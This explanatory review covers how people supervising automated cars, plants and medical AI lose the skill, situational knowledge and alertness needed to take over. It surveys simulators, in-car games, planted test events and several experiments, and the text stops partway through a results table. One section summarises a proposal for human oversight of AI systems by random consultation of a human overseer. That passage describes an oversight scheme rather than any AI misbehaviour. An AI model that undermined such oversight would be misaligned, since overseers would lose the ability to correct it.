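# Simulators and games for keeping people ready to take over from automated systems

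## Why do people lose the ability to take over from a machine that works well?

Automated systems do much of the routine work of flying airliners, running chemical plants and, increasingly, driving cars. Most have a person in reserve who supervises or does something else nearby, and who steps in when the machine reaches its limits. A takeover includes both the moment that person resumes control and the actions that follow. Researchers have argued for more than forty years that people in this role get worse at taking over, partly because the machine works well. Simulator sessions, games and staged test events are some of the ways to try to keep them ready.

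Suppose a driver has been reading while their car drives itself along a motorway at 100 km/h. A chime and a light come on as a takeover request, a signal that the driver must resume control. Roadworks block the lane ahead, and the car will reach them in ten seconds, or about 280 metres. The driver has to put the book down, find the wheel and pedals, work out which lanes are free and what the cars behind are doing, and then brake or steer without causing an accident.

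This driver may lack the skill after months of hardly ever changing lanes by hand. The driver certainly doesn't know what the traffic is doing now, having been reading instead of watching the road, and may be half asleep after a long, uneventful stretch. Readiness means having the skill, the knowledge of the present situation and the alertness to take over safely. Skill fades over long disuse and alertness within about half an hour, while knowledge of the traffic starts to go out of date as soon as the driver looks down at the book.

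The level of automation determines what a driver may do in the meantime. Under partial automation (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road throughout. Under conditional automation (Level 3), the car drives itself under set conditions, and the driver may do other things but must respond to a takeover request. The reader with the book is in a Level 3 car, since reading in a Level 2 car would be misuse.

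Partial automation is a common option on new cars. Some systems, such as General Motors' Super Cruise and Ford's BlueCruise, let drivers take their hands off the wheel. Conditional automation (Level 3) is still rare. Mercedes-Benz began selling its Drive Pilot system in Germany in 2022 and BMW followed with its own in 2024, but Handelsblatt reported in January 2026 that Mercedes would leave Drive Pilot out of its revised S-Class. Chinese regulators approved two Level 3 models for limited use in December 2025.

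### How long a takeover takes

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed a hundred articles on drivers resuming control. They count takeover time from the request to the driver's first deliberate input, usually a turn of the steering wheel beyond 2 degrees or a press on the brake beyond 10 percent of its travel. An earlier analysis of 520 takeover cases, which they cite, gives an average of 2.72 seconds. The averages of the individual studies behind that figure run from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so it describes no particular driver very well. Some of the results that Liang and colleagues collected show what moves it:

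| Drivers and situation | Takeover time |
|---|---|
| Younger drivers, reading, light traffic, low urgency | mean 3.61 s |
| Older drivers, reading, light traffic, low urgency | mean 4.33 s |
| Younger drivers, no other task, light traffic, high urgency | mean 2.58 s |
| Younger drivers, no other task, dense traffic, high urgency | mean 3.52 s |
| Drivers at 100 km/h with ten seconds' warning | median 3.5 s, range 1.4 to 6.7 s |

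On these figures, the driver who is reading will most likely act with five or six seconds to spare. But some drivers take much longer than most to take over, so a warning time chosen for the average driver can leave the slowest with hardly any margin.

A quick takeover can still be a poor one. In one of the reviewed experiments, at 120 km/h, drivers with five seconds' warning acted after 2.10 seconds on average, and drivers with seven seconds' warning after 2.89. People use extra time if they have it and tend to overreact if they don't. Seven seconds is a common allowance in experiments, but the researchers in this one found that even with that long, drivers had a poor grasp of the situation. Two other teams noticed that the time drivers need to get their hands and feet in place hardly changes between scenarios. Understanding what is going on seems to be the slow and variable part.

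### The picture of the situation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described the same gap in industrial control rooms. She wrote mainly about process plants where operators had gone from running the process by hand to watching a computer run it. An operator in manual control has what she called working storage: he keeps in his head the results of predictions and decisions he has already made about the process, in a form he can use for what comes next, rather than raw readings.

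Operators need time to build up a picture of what a process is doing. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room fifteen to thirty minutes before taking charge, to get a feel for the process. An operator who must take over suddenly from an automatic system doesn't have that time, and acts on very little information until he has been able to check and think.

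A driver's working storage is smaller and changes faster, but it is similar in kind. It holds, for example, the lorry about to pull out, or the motorcycle that was in the mirror a moment ago and must now be alongside. A driver who looks up from a book has to build this from nothing. A driver who has watched the road under partial automation is better prepared, though Bainbridge doubted that people who are not in control of a system ever know its state in as much detail as those who are.

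Automation can also hide a developing fault. A controller that keeps correcting for the fault holds the readings steady, so the operator may not see the trend until it is beyond control. The operator then takes over a process that is already in trouble.

### Skill

Understanding the situation well is of limited use to an operator who can no longer carry out the right response. Bainbridge compares experienced and inexperienced operators moving a process to a new level. An experienced operator gets the output there smoothly and quickly with few adjustments, while under an inexperienced one it oscillates around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when. An experienced operator who has spent a long time only monitoring may therefore perform like an inexperienced one.

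An operator who no longer trusts his feel for the controls has to make a change and wait to see what happens. If the result looks wrong, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he misjudged the adjustment, and correcting his own errors adds to his workload. All this happens at the worst time, because a manual takeover usually means that something has already gone wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the operator at that moment needs to be more skilled and less loaded than average, which is the opposite of what automation tends to produce.

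The ability to diagnose problems declines in a similar way. People recall knowledge easily when they use it often, and they acquire the knowledge needed for diagnosis only by using it and seeing whether it worked. Bainbridge expected people to retain little from classroom teaching without practical exercises. She also suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

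Her argument rested on industrial experience and a few older experiments. More recently, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the effect in medicine. Their paper, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that had introduced AI software to mark suspected polyps on the screen during bowel examinations. The clinics used the software on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before it was introduced with those from the three months after.

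Before, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients. Afterwards they found one in 22.4 percent of 648 patients. The drop was 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and it persisted after adjustment for the patients' age and sex. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

But this was a retrospective observational study, and other things changed along with the software. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the clinics to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent looking. Detection of advanced adenomas did not change.

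In the later period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it a few months earlier, although the difference is not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI because exposure to it had worsened performance in the unaided groups. But a busier clinic or a different mix of patients would also explain why the later rates, with and without the software, were both lower than the earlier one.

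*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI in clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of this kind of skill loss other than the Polish study. A prospective trial has since failed to find the effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before they had the software and 27.2 percent after it was removed. Among less experienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent. Neither change was statistically significant, though the trial could have missed a modest one.

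The two results may be compatible. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested doctors after the AI was gone for good, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The effect may last only while doctors continue to use the AI. The Polish case is closer to a takeover, because a reserve driver or operator relies on the machine until it stops. It is also unclear what the Polish doctors lost, if anything. Budzyń and colleagues suppose that people used to such support become less motivated and less focused without it, so the loss may be as much of attention as of skill.

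### Alertness

Of the three, attention has been studied in experiments the longest. In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, notes that the operators were well trained and highly motivated, but missed more and more submarines as a watch went on.

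In *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*, Shalev recounts how Mackworth reduced the job to its essentials. People watched a six-inch pointer move round a blank white surface, one step every second. Twelve times in twenty minutes, or about once in a hundred movements, the pointer skipped a step, and the watcher had to report it. Some watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

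*Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that when people watched for signals for two hours, detection fell by about 10 percent after the first thirty minutes, then declined more slowly. This is called the vigilance decrement, vigilance being the ability to keep watching for rare events over a long period. A break restored performance completely. One group, waiting for a telephone message while they watched, did worse overall but improved sharply when the message came and urged them to try harder. Another group had a second display that showed an aircraft and warned them to expect more signals while it crossed a danger zone. This made no difference, so understanding why the task mattered was evidently not enough to improve performance.

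Later work has repeatedly confirmed the decline, with at least half of the eventual loss typically occurring within the first fifteen minutes. Detection also gets worse as signals get rarer, so the less often a machine fails, the harder each failure is to catch. Bainbridge took the half-hour limit to mean that people cannot do the basic job of watching for unlikely faults and that an alarm has to do it for them, but she then asked who would notice when the alarm had stopped working.

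Psychologists still disagree about what declines. A watcher may become less able to tell a signal from the background (a loss of sensitivity), or may demand more evidence before reporting one (a stricter response criterion). Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace the dispute to 1963, when one pair of researchers blamed the criterion and another pair found a loss of sensitivity. They also take seriously the simpler possibility that people stop attending for stretches because they look away, daydream or doze. Such lapses are hard to distinguish statistically from a combination of the other two changes. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, cite recent experiments in which a stricter criterion and lapses of attention predicted the decrement more reliably than lost sensitivity did. The difference matters in practice because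 a driver with a strict criterion sees the brake lights ahead but hesitates, while a driver in a lapse doesn't see them.

Explanations of the cause fall into two groups, which *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* (Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues, 2019) calls overload and underload. The overload explanation is that watching is hard work and uses up mental resources, while the underload explanation is that the task offers so little stimulation that attention drifts. Having too little to do can produce a state that driving researchers call passive fatigue.

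*Active and Passive Fatigue in Simulated Driving* (Saxby, Matthews and colleagues, 2013) distinguished passive fatigue from the ordinary tiredness that comes from effort. It reported two simulator studies with students, 108 in the first and 168 in the second. Some drivers had to fight gusts of wind, which produced active fatigue, while others sat in a fully automated car, which produced passive fatigue. Drivers in the wind became distressed and overloaded but kept trying, whereas those in the automated car became disengaged and much less interested in the task. The second study added an emergency. Only the drivers with passive fatigue were slower to brake and steer, and they were also more likely to crash. Yet they did no worse than anyone else on a measure of ordinary vehicle control, so their routine driving would not have revealed the problem.

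## What has been proposed to keep people ready?

Bainbridge described it as a paradox that automation gives the operator a task that only someone already in control of the process can do. The direct remedy is to put the operator back in control now and then. Where that is impractical, people have proposed simulators, games and fake emergencies.

These substitutes differ in what the person does, when they do it, and whether they know it isn't real. There are four kinds, one of which, games played while the machine works, comes in two versions.

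| What the person does | When | Does the person know it is simulated? | What it should restore | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practises takeovers in a simulator or driving game | Off duty | Yes | Skill | The skill carries over to the real machine and lasts until needed |
| Plays a game while the machine works: unrelated to the road | During automated operation | Yes | Alertness | An alert player can switch quickly to driving |
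| Plays a game while the machine works: built on the road | During automated operation | Yes | Alertness and knowledge of the situation | The game draws attention to what a driver needs to see |
| Plays a game that trains attention in general | Off duty | Yes | Alertness, through better vigilance | Attention trained on one task improves on others |
| Responds to planted events | During real work | Sometimes only afterwards | Alertness, and skill if the person has to act | The fakes resemble real events, and people go on trusting real alarms |

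Timing limits what each remedy can do. Off-duty practice can build skills that drivers use weeks later, but it can't give them knowledge of the traffic around them when they take over. It therefore has to work through transfer, which means improvement on a task or in a setting other than the one practised.

### Hands-on control

Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift. She added, "If this suggestion is laughable then simulator practice must be provided." Some operators evidently wanted the practice. At one automated plant she knew of, they switched the process to manual on the night shift unless management was there. She had less faith in having operators log readings, a traditional way to hold their attention, because people can write numbers down without noticing what they are.

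Operators who control the real plant by hand don't have to transfer skills from a simulator or game, and they learn the plant's current state as they work. The drawback is that the company presumably automated the plant because the machine runs it better than they do.

*Keeping the driver in the loop in conditionally automated driving* (Dillmann, den Hartigh and colleagues, 2021) tested a version of this in a BMW simulator. The 88 participants rode for about 13 minutes at 130 km/h in a simulated Level 3 car while picking out numbers from a stream of letters. For about half of them, the car switched its automation off four times, with five seconds' notice, and made them drive by hand for 30 seconds. Some drivers saw the letters on the windscreen, close to their line of sight to the road, and others on a tablet near the gear lever. At the end of the ride, two crashed vehicles appeared round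 a bend, 4.8 seconds ahead.

Drivers who had spent those two minutes at the wheel switched off the automation sooner and steered more steadily, although the effects were small to medium. They did not put their hands on the wheel any sooner. Showing the letters on the windscreen also helped. Drivers who had both reacted 0.55 seconds sooner than drivers who had neither, a time in which the car travels about 20 metres at that speed, and their steering varied 37 percent less.

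All 88 participants had rehearsed the same four handovers in a practice ride just beforehand. The experiment therefore supports using short spells of driving to stay ready for a quarter of an hour, but we can learn little from it about a driver who has hardly steered for a year. Dillmann and colleagues also excluded 52 of the 140 people they recruited, mostly because of software errors.

### Practice off duty

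How good a simulator has to be depends on what the operator must learn. Bainbridge thought that a very primitive one could teach the basic behaviour of a process. Simple pictures are enough for learning to recognise faults that show in steady readings, if the operator has time to wait for those readings. Learning to recognise faults that show only as changes over time requires a simulator that reproduces those changes. Operators who must react quickly and accurately need a high-fidelity simulator, and Bainbridge regarded that expense as unavoidable.

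She also distinguished emergencies by their speed. If a failure unfolds within a few seconds, the response has to be automatic. If engineers can't provide a reliable automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. In slower failures, operators can gain time with responses they have practised until they can do them without thinking. If there are too many actions for the time available, the machine should take some of them. Since no simulator can reproduce an unknown fault, she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies.

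A later patent document, *Systems and Methods for Virtual Reality Based Driver Situational Awareness Recovery Training*, proposes similar practice for drivers. It describes a simulation that records a driver's performance and calculates a competency score. The training is for recovering awareness, the skill of looking up and working out what is going on. A session can improve that skill, though it can't provide knowledge of any particular road.

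*Partially Automated Vehicle Simulation for Studying Driver Distraction in Real Scenarios* (Bendahmane and Ribas-Xirgo, 2024) proposes a much cheaper simple driving game set in the player's own neighbourhood. The software takes the area's streets and buildings from OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world, turns them into plain three-dimensional shapes, and adds other cars and wandering pedestrians. The player picks a destination, and the car starts driving itself. At random points it heads for another vehicle or a pedestrian, and the player has to take over in time, using a gaming wheel or, if there isn't one, the keyboard.

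Each avoided accident earns 40 points divided by the reaction time in seconds, and each crash costs 50. On the one sample journey that Bendahmane and Ribas-Xirgo report, the player met four dangers:

| Danger | Reaction time | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 0.506 s | +79.1 |
| Pedestrian | 0.701 s | +57.1 |
| Vehicle | none (crash) | −50.0 |
| Pedestrian | 0.670 s | +59.7 |
| Total | | 145.9 |

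This formula rewards speed so heavily that a driver who took the average 2.72 seconds would earn only 15 points. Players would soon learn to press a key before looking, which is a bad habit for driving. The designers call their scoring simple and invite others to change it. A better version might give points for choosing the right manoeuvre.

The familiar streets are meant to keep players interested despite the crude graphics. Bendahmane and Ribas-Xirgo note that driving experiments often have only 30 or 40 participants, and hope a light game could reach far more people and help driving schools. They present the game as a proof of concept and did not test whether playing it makes people better at taking over.

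### How much practice would a game add?

Simulated takeovers are attractive because people can practise so many of them. Suppose, for illustration, that a driver has 1.5 real takeovers a year and plays a driving game once a month, with five takeovers in each session. The game would provide 12 × 5 = 60 takeovers a year, 40 times as many as the road.

Real takeovers would come eight months apart on average. If they came at random, about 22 percent of drivers would go a whole year without one (e^−1.5 ≈ 0.22). A driver who kept up the monthly sessions would never go much more than a month without practice. The game's designer can also make every takeover in the game hard. If one real takeover in twenty were dangerous (again an assumption), a driver would meet a dangerous one about every 13 years.

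So the game changes exposure enormously, but its value depends on transfer. Let *t* be the value of one simulated takeover as a fraction of a real one. A year of sessions is then worth 60*t* real takeovers:

- If *t* is 0.5, the sessions are worth 30 real takeovers.
- If *t* is only 0.025, they are worth 1.5, which still doubles the driver's yearly experience.
- If *t* is zero, they are worth nothing, and if the game teaches people to act before they look, *t* could be negative.

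Only an experiment can show what *t* is. In the sum, the fifth takeover of an evening also counts as much as the first, which is doubtful. Someone practising takeovers expects one, unlike a driver who is reading a book.

### Games while the car drives itself

Many trains have a dead man's switch, a control that the driver must operate at intervals to keep the train from braking. In *Method and system for controlling a vehicle during an autonomous control mode*, a patent assigned to Ford, Wolter and Golm (2016) object that people learn to do this by reflex and can do it even when half asleep. They propose that the car give the driver small mental tasks instead, such as arithmetic, quiz questions, foreign vocabulary or a memory game.

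If the driver doesn't respond to a task within ten seconds, a warning tone sounds. After ten more seconds a message announces that the car is going to stop, and ten seconds later it stops, on the hard shoulder if necessary. The driver can give a right or wrong answer, but one who always picks the first option may be treated as inattentive. The next task follows about 30 seconds after an answer. If each answer takes ten seconds, that is about 90 tasks an hour. The patent also allows video games, perhaps against people in other cars, which many drivers would probably prefer. If the driver has to take over, the message appears on top of the task, where the driver is already looking.

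This might well help against passive fatigue, because it gives an idle driver something to do. But Wolter and Golm also assume that a driver writing emails is attentive enough, and their system stops setting tasks in that case. By the same standard, a driver absorbed in a book would count as ready even without knowing what is on the road.

A game based on the road around the car might supply some of that knowledge. Connected Automated Driving's *A new study on gaming in autonomous vehicles* (2019) describes three games from the University of Waterloo in Canada, for cars at Level 3 and above. Players compete or cooperate with people in nearby cars, and the games use the real view outside so that drivers can still attend to the traffic. This works only if the game draws players' attention to the same things as driving does, because a player looking for an opponent two lanes away could miss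 the brake lights straight ahead.

The link between the game and the road can also be much looser. *In-Vehicle Gaming Systems and Methods*, a General Motors patent application (Mehdi, Liu and colleagues, 2022), describes a game in which virtual rain falls when it is raining outside and objects shake when the car hits a pothole. These effects might make the game more immersive, but the player would learn nothing from them about a lorry in the next lane.

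The steering wheel, which is unused while the car drives itself, could also serve as the game controller. The plainest argument for using it this way to keep drivers in practice comes from an amateur blog post, *A solution for semi-autonomous vehicles* (2017). It suggests disconnecting the controls during automated driving, putting transparent screens over the windows and letting the driver play a racing game. The author guesses that a few minutes a day would probably be enough to maintain the skill, and adds that pilots could do something similar.

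Companies have explored parts of the hardware, mostly for entertainment. At the 2017 Shanghai motor show, the Chinese carmaker Chery presented a concept car whose steering wheel doubles as a game controller, according to The Drive's *The Chery Tiggo Concept's Steering Wheel Lets You Play Video Games*. Sony's 2022 patent application *Device, method and computer program* covers electronics that read a vehicle's control commands and pass them to a game or simulator. Mehdi and colleagues use the wheel and pedals as game controls only when the car is parked.

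A racing game played with the car's own controls gives the driver practice in using them, and the driver already has both hands on the wheel when the takeover request comes. But a player halfway round a virtual hairpin would be holding the wheel at the wrong angle, and the car would have to realign it before handing over. A racing game also rewards speed and narrow escapes. If the game fills the windows, it hides the road, so the driver may gain some steering practice while knowing less about the situation.

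### Games that train attention

In attention training, people would use their own time to play a game in which they watch for rare targets rather than drive. They would receive feedback, known as knowledge of results, on which targets they caught, which they missed and which alarms were false. Ideally, this would make them better at any job that involves watching for rare events, such as monitoring the road or checking X-ray images.

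This proposal requires skills to transfer between the least similar tasks, because the game may have nothing in common with the job except the watching. How well it could work also depends on what goes wrong during a long watch. Feedback might teach people that they are demanding too much evidence before they report a target, but how it would stop them from daydreaming an hour into a real shift is less obvious. Wolter and Golm make a modest claim of this sort, listing mental skills training as an additional benefit of their quizzes.

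### Planted events

People overseeing a reliable machine rarely need to act, so some designers have added false events for them to respond to. Airport screeners work with threat image projection, software that inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into X-ray images of real baggage. *Data processing system for guidance, control, and testing autonomous vehicle features* (Lundsgaard, 2018), a patent assigned to the insurance company Allstate, proposes planted events for cars and cites a threat image projection product. The patent compares drivers who rely on automation to athletes who lose a skill through lack of practice.

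In one example, a car approaching a motorway switches off its automatic lane changing and speed control and tells the driver to merge by hand. If the driver takes too long to respond, the automation comes back on. In another example, the car finds a straight, empty stretch of road, projects a deer onto the head-up display, and checks whether the driver brakes or changes lanes.

The merge test is essentially a timed version of Bainbridge's hands-on control, since the driver actually has to join the traffic. The deer test simulates the hazard, but the driver may swerve a real car to avoid it.

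The patent's claims require the car to indicate that a test is starting. The alert may be identical to the one for a real emergency, however, so a driver may not know at first which it is. Drivers may also be allowed to choose when they are tested, for example between 4 and 6 pm, which would make the tests less annoying but also less of a surprise. (The opposite mistake is possible as well, if someone thinks they are playing a game and is in fact controlling a real vehicle.)

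Lundsgaard's system scores drivers on response time and on a checklist, which for a lane change includes signalling, looking in the mirror and checking the blind spot. Drivers can see how they compare with others and where they need to improve. A poor score can also raise their insurance premium or lock them out of some automated features. These penalties give drivers a reason to take the tests seriously, but they also make the practice feel more like an exam.

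Planted events have the advantage of happening where and when readiness matters. A driver who expects a test at any time has a reason to stay alert, and a driver who has to merge must quickly work out what the surrounding traffic is doing. This works only if drivers keep believing the alerts, and Bainbridge warned that operators would lose trust in a computer if someone artificially made it fail more often.

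### Consulting a human at random

One proposal for overseeing AI systems gives people practice on real cases instead of fake ones. *Human in counterfactual loop*, an undated Arbital essay, describes the idea. It is filed under the AI control blog of the researcher Paul Christiano, who usually gets the credit for the idea. The idea dates from 2016 at the latest, since Kumar (2016), in the Future of Life Institute page *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, lists Christiano's project "Counterfactual Human Oversight" with a recommended grant of $50,000.

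Whenever the system needs a human judgement, it randomly selects a small share of cases, 0.001 percent in the essay's example, to send to a human overseer with the relevant context. The overseer can take minutes or hours to think, and the answer may arrive long after the system has acted. Whether or not it consults the overseer, the system predicts what the overseer would say if asked, and uses that prediction to decide what to do.

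At that rate, a group of machines making a million decisions a day (an assumed figure) would send about ten of them to the overseer. The essay gives two reasons for never reducing the share to zero. The system needs some real answers to learn from, and the human needs to stay in practice, because someone who steps in only once a century may have forgotten what to do. The essay describes this as a very weak requirement, since one person can cover thousands of machines and get regular practice from a tiny share of their decisions.

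This practice exercises careful judgement, with time to study the context, and would not prepare anyone to take over within seconds. A random sample will also consist mostly of ordinary decisions. If one decision in 10,000 were dangerous, an overseer who saw ten a day would see a dangerous one about every three years. To get more practice at recognising dangerous decisions, the overseer would need cases that someone had picked for their difficulty or made up.

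## Does simulator practice make drivers better at taking over?

Several experiments have found that trained drivers take over sooner than drivers given only basic instructions or a manual. But training usually includes a lot of explanation as well as practice, so it isn't obvious which of them makes drivers take over sooner. Wang, Wang and colleagues tested explanation with and without practice in *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*.

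The researchers recruited 48 new drivers in China, with an average age of 22. All had got their licence within the past year, had driven less than 5,000 km in that time, and had never used driver assistance. Everyone had a half-hour introduction to a simulator with three large screens, then a short drive that included one takeover request. The researchers then split them into three groups of 16 and gave each group a different kind of training.

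The first group learned only how to use the system. The second had lessons on knowledge and attitudes. They discussed recent crashes involving driving automation and watched accident videos. They also learned what a Level 3 car can and cannot do, how a demanding secondary task slows the return to driving, and who is liable under Chinese rules if a driver responds too late.

The third group had the same lessons and then practised. The trainers broke a takeover into three steps:

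1. Drop the secondary task and scan the important areas around the car.
2. Switch off the automation, either by braking or steering or by pressing a button on a screen.
3. Watch how the traffic develops and choose what to do, such as braking, accelerating or changing lanes.

Drivers rehearsed the whole sequence four times in simulation. After each attempt, they received feedback on how quickly and accurately they had done it.

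In the test, each person took one drive on a road with a 120 km/h limit and had to take over four times. Before each takeover, they did two-digit sums at their own pace or a memory task at a set pace. A voice then announced roadworks or thick fog ahead, and they had six or ten seconds to take over.

| Measure | Lessons, compared with basic instruction | Lessons and practice, compared with basic instruction | Lessons and practice, compared with lessons alone |
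|---|---|---|---|
| Time to switch off the automation | 0.85 s shorter | 0.82 s shorter | no significant difference |
| Time to first look at the road | 0.65 s shorter | 0.76 s shorter | no significant difference |
| Time spent looking at the secondary task before the request | 14.6 points less | 22.8 points less | 8.2 points less, not quite significant |
| Time spent looking at the road ahead before the request | 10.7 points more | 13.1 points more | no significant difference |
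| Average distance from the lane centre | no significant difference | 0.11 m less | no significant difference |
| Workload, on a scale of 0 to 20 | no significant difference | 2.4 lower | 1.6 lower |
| Rise in heart rate | no significant difference | 0.7 beats a minute less | no significant difference |

("Points" are percentage points of viewing time.)

### What practice added to the lessons

Both fuller programmes cut takeover time by about 0.8 seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels some 28 metres. That is a useful gain when drivers get only six seconds' warning. But drivers who rehearsed four takeovers were no faster than those who only had the lessons. Judging by the width of the confidence intervals, the experiment could have missed a gain from practice of up to about 0.4 seconds.

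The clearest benefit of practice over lessons alone is that drivers who had practised rated the workload of takeovers lower than both other groups did. This could matter on the road, since a driver with capacity to spare can think about the traffic as well as the controls. However, the ratings are self-reported, and people who have just rehearsed a task may expect it to feel easier.

Practice also changed what drivers did before the takeover request. They glanced at the secondary task over a third less often than either of the other groups and completed fewer sums. They looked around more, but mostly at what the researchers called sky and roadsides, which got 5.5 percentage points more of their time than after lessons alone. Mirrors got only 0.3 points more. A broader gaze is probably a good sign in a new driver, but more attention to the cars behind would be better.

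Wang and colleagues report that practice widened the area drivers scanned while they did the sums, but at least one of their figures for this must be wrong. They put the practice group's area 0.21 above the lessons group's and 0.10 above the basic group's, which would place the lessons group 0.11 below the basic group. Yet they report the lessons group as 0.19 above it. During the memory task, which drivers could not pause, the area scanned did not differ significantly between the groups.

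The evidence on steering is weaker than the paper's conclusions suggest. The researchers conclude that practice kept drivers closer to the lane centre than either alternative, but their results show this only against basic instruction, and the difference is 11 centimetres. They compared the groups on 19 measures, counting each area of the view separately. Even if training had no effect, chance would produce about one significant result on average at the usual 5 percent level. The steering and heart rate results only just reach that level, but the takeover time result is far too strong to explain by chance.

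It's also unclear how much of the faster takeover comes from skill. Both of the faster groups had been watching the road more before the request, so they may have had less to catch up on. Taking over faster is safer, but the improvement comes partly from drivers doing less of what a Level 3 car is supposed to let them do. A driver who wants to read for half an hour still needs to be good at switching from the book back to driving.

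### How much one earlier takeover helps

Even the group with basic instruction had taken over once before the test, and people seem to learn a great deal from their first takeover.

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with a total of 4,556 participants and produced the 2.72-second average for takeover time. Each of its 520 figures is an average for a group of drivers under particular conditions. In studies that compared a first takeover with a second, drivers were 1.00 second faster the second time. This is a large effect, close to the 1.33 seconds that drivers lose by holding a phone or other device.

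One earlier takeover therefore shortens the next by about as much as the whole programme of lessons did in the Chinese experiment. The comparison is rough, since the drivers and tasks differed, but it may explain why practice made so little difference to speed in that experiment. All the drivers had already done their first takeover, the most instructive one, before the third group began to practise. That group's four further takeovers gave it no measurable advantage in speed over the group that had only had lessons.

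A driving game could supply dozens of takeovers a year, but if drivers get faster mostly from the first one or two, the fifth takeover of an evening is worth much less than the first. For later ones to be useful, drivers would have to learn something else from them, such as how to choose the right manoeuvre in unfamiliar traffic.

Part of the one-second gain may come from expectation rather than learning. Someone who has just had one takeover request in an experiment will reasonably expect another. Zhang and colleagues also found that drivers were 0.54 seconds faster when they could anticipate a request, either because it came on a schedule or because the traffic or weather signalled it. That estimate, which rests on at most five studies, suggests that expectation could account for a good share of the improvement. Drivers would lose that share after months of uneventful motorway driving.

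Taking over faster is not always better, and Zhang and colleagues argue against treating a low average takeover time as a goal in itself. They would still put effort into preparing and training drivers rather than inventing new kinds of takeover request, most of which make little difference.

### Practice compared with a manual

New car buyers are more likely to get a manual than a lesson. Sportillo, Paljic and colleagues (2018) compared practice with something close to a manual in *Light Virtual Reality Systems for the Training of Conditionally Automated Vehicle Drivers*. Several of them worked for the French carmaker PSA, and they wanted a system cheap and portable enough for car dealerships.

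All 60 participants watched a short introductory video. One group then read eight slides of text and pictures explaining what to do in manual driving, in automated driving and at a takeover request. The other two groups went through an interactive tutorial in which a recorded assistant told them what to do at each step on an empty two-lane road. One of these groups sat in a simple simulator with a real car seat and dashboard in front of a television screen. The other wore a virtual-reality headset and used a gaming wheel.

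The test used a different and much better simulator, which had the front half of a real car and a panoramic display. Some takeover requests came because a stationary car blocked the lane, and others because a sensor had failed. Drivers were doing something else on a tablet when the request came, and had ten seconds to take over.

| Training | Average time to take back control |
|---|---|
| Slides | 5.15 s |
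| Simple simulator | 3.17 s |
| Headset and gaming wheel | 3.16 s |

Everyone took over, but the two groups that had practised did so about two seconds sooner. Practising with the headset worked as well as practising in the simulator, and participants preferred the headset. Expensive equipment therefore seems unnecessary for learning what to do when the car signals for a takeover. This fits Bainbridge's view that basic lessons need only a primitive simulator, though the result offers little evidence about fast, accurate handling.

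A two-second advantage is much larger than anything practice achieved in the Chinese experiment, probably because the people who read the slides had never taken over before the test began. The meta-analysis suggests that a first takeover alone might account for around half the gap. Some of the rest may come from knowing where the controls are and what the warning sounds like. The result is a good argument for letting every new owner try a takeover or two before setting off, but not for a long course of practice.

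Sportillo and colleagues planned to turn the tutorial into a serious game (one designed to teach) that would adjust its instruction to the player. An experiment would have to compare this game with the same tutorial without the game elements to show that those elements help, because any interactive training would probably look good compared with a manual.

### Teaching drivers what to look for

If explanation can speed up takeovers as much as rehearsal does, its content matters. In *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*, Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020) tried teaching drivers a fixed routine called CHAT (check, assess and takeover), much as driving instructors teach "mirror, signal, manoeuvre". The driver first checks their own state, the hazards, the mirrors and the blind spot. They then assess their position, the road, the situation and what they will have to do before taking the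 controls.

The training was a 15-minute slide presentation narrated by an actor. It explained the levels of automation and the driver's responsibilities, then showed a traffic scene from above. Trainees had to work out what the driver of a blue car should check before taking over, and then the narrator explained the answer. A comparison group spent 15 minutes with a user manual modelled on Tesla's. Both groups then had a five-minute practice drive with one takeover, so the experiment tests the presentation rather than simulator practice.

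For the main drive, participants brought something they would like to do in a self-driving car, and most chose phones, tablets or laptops. After about ten minutes of automated driving, the car gave them 60 seconds to prepare, followed by a ten-second countdown. When the warning began, another car came up close behind and stayed there, clearly visible in the mirrors.

| | CHAT training (11 drivers) | Manual (13 drivers) |
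|---|---|---|
| Mirror checks during automated driving | 37.8 | 15.8 |
| Mirror checks between the warning and manual driving | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| Time from the warning to the first look at the road | 7.3 s | 21.3 s |
| Further time before leaving the secondary task for good | 1.8 s | 11.2 s |
| Drivers who saw the tailgating car | 10 | 3 |

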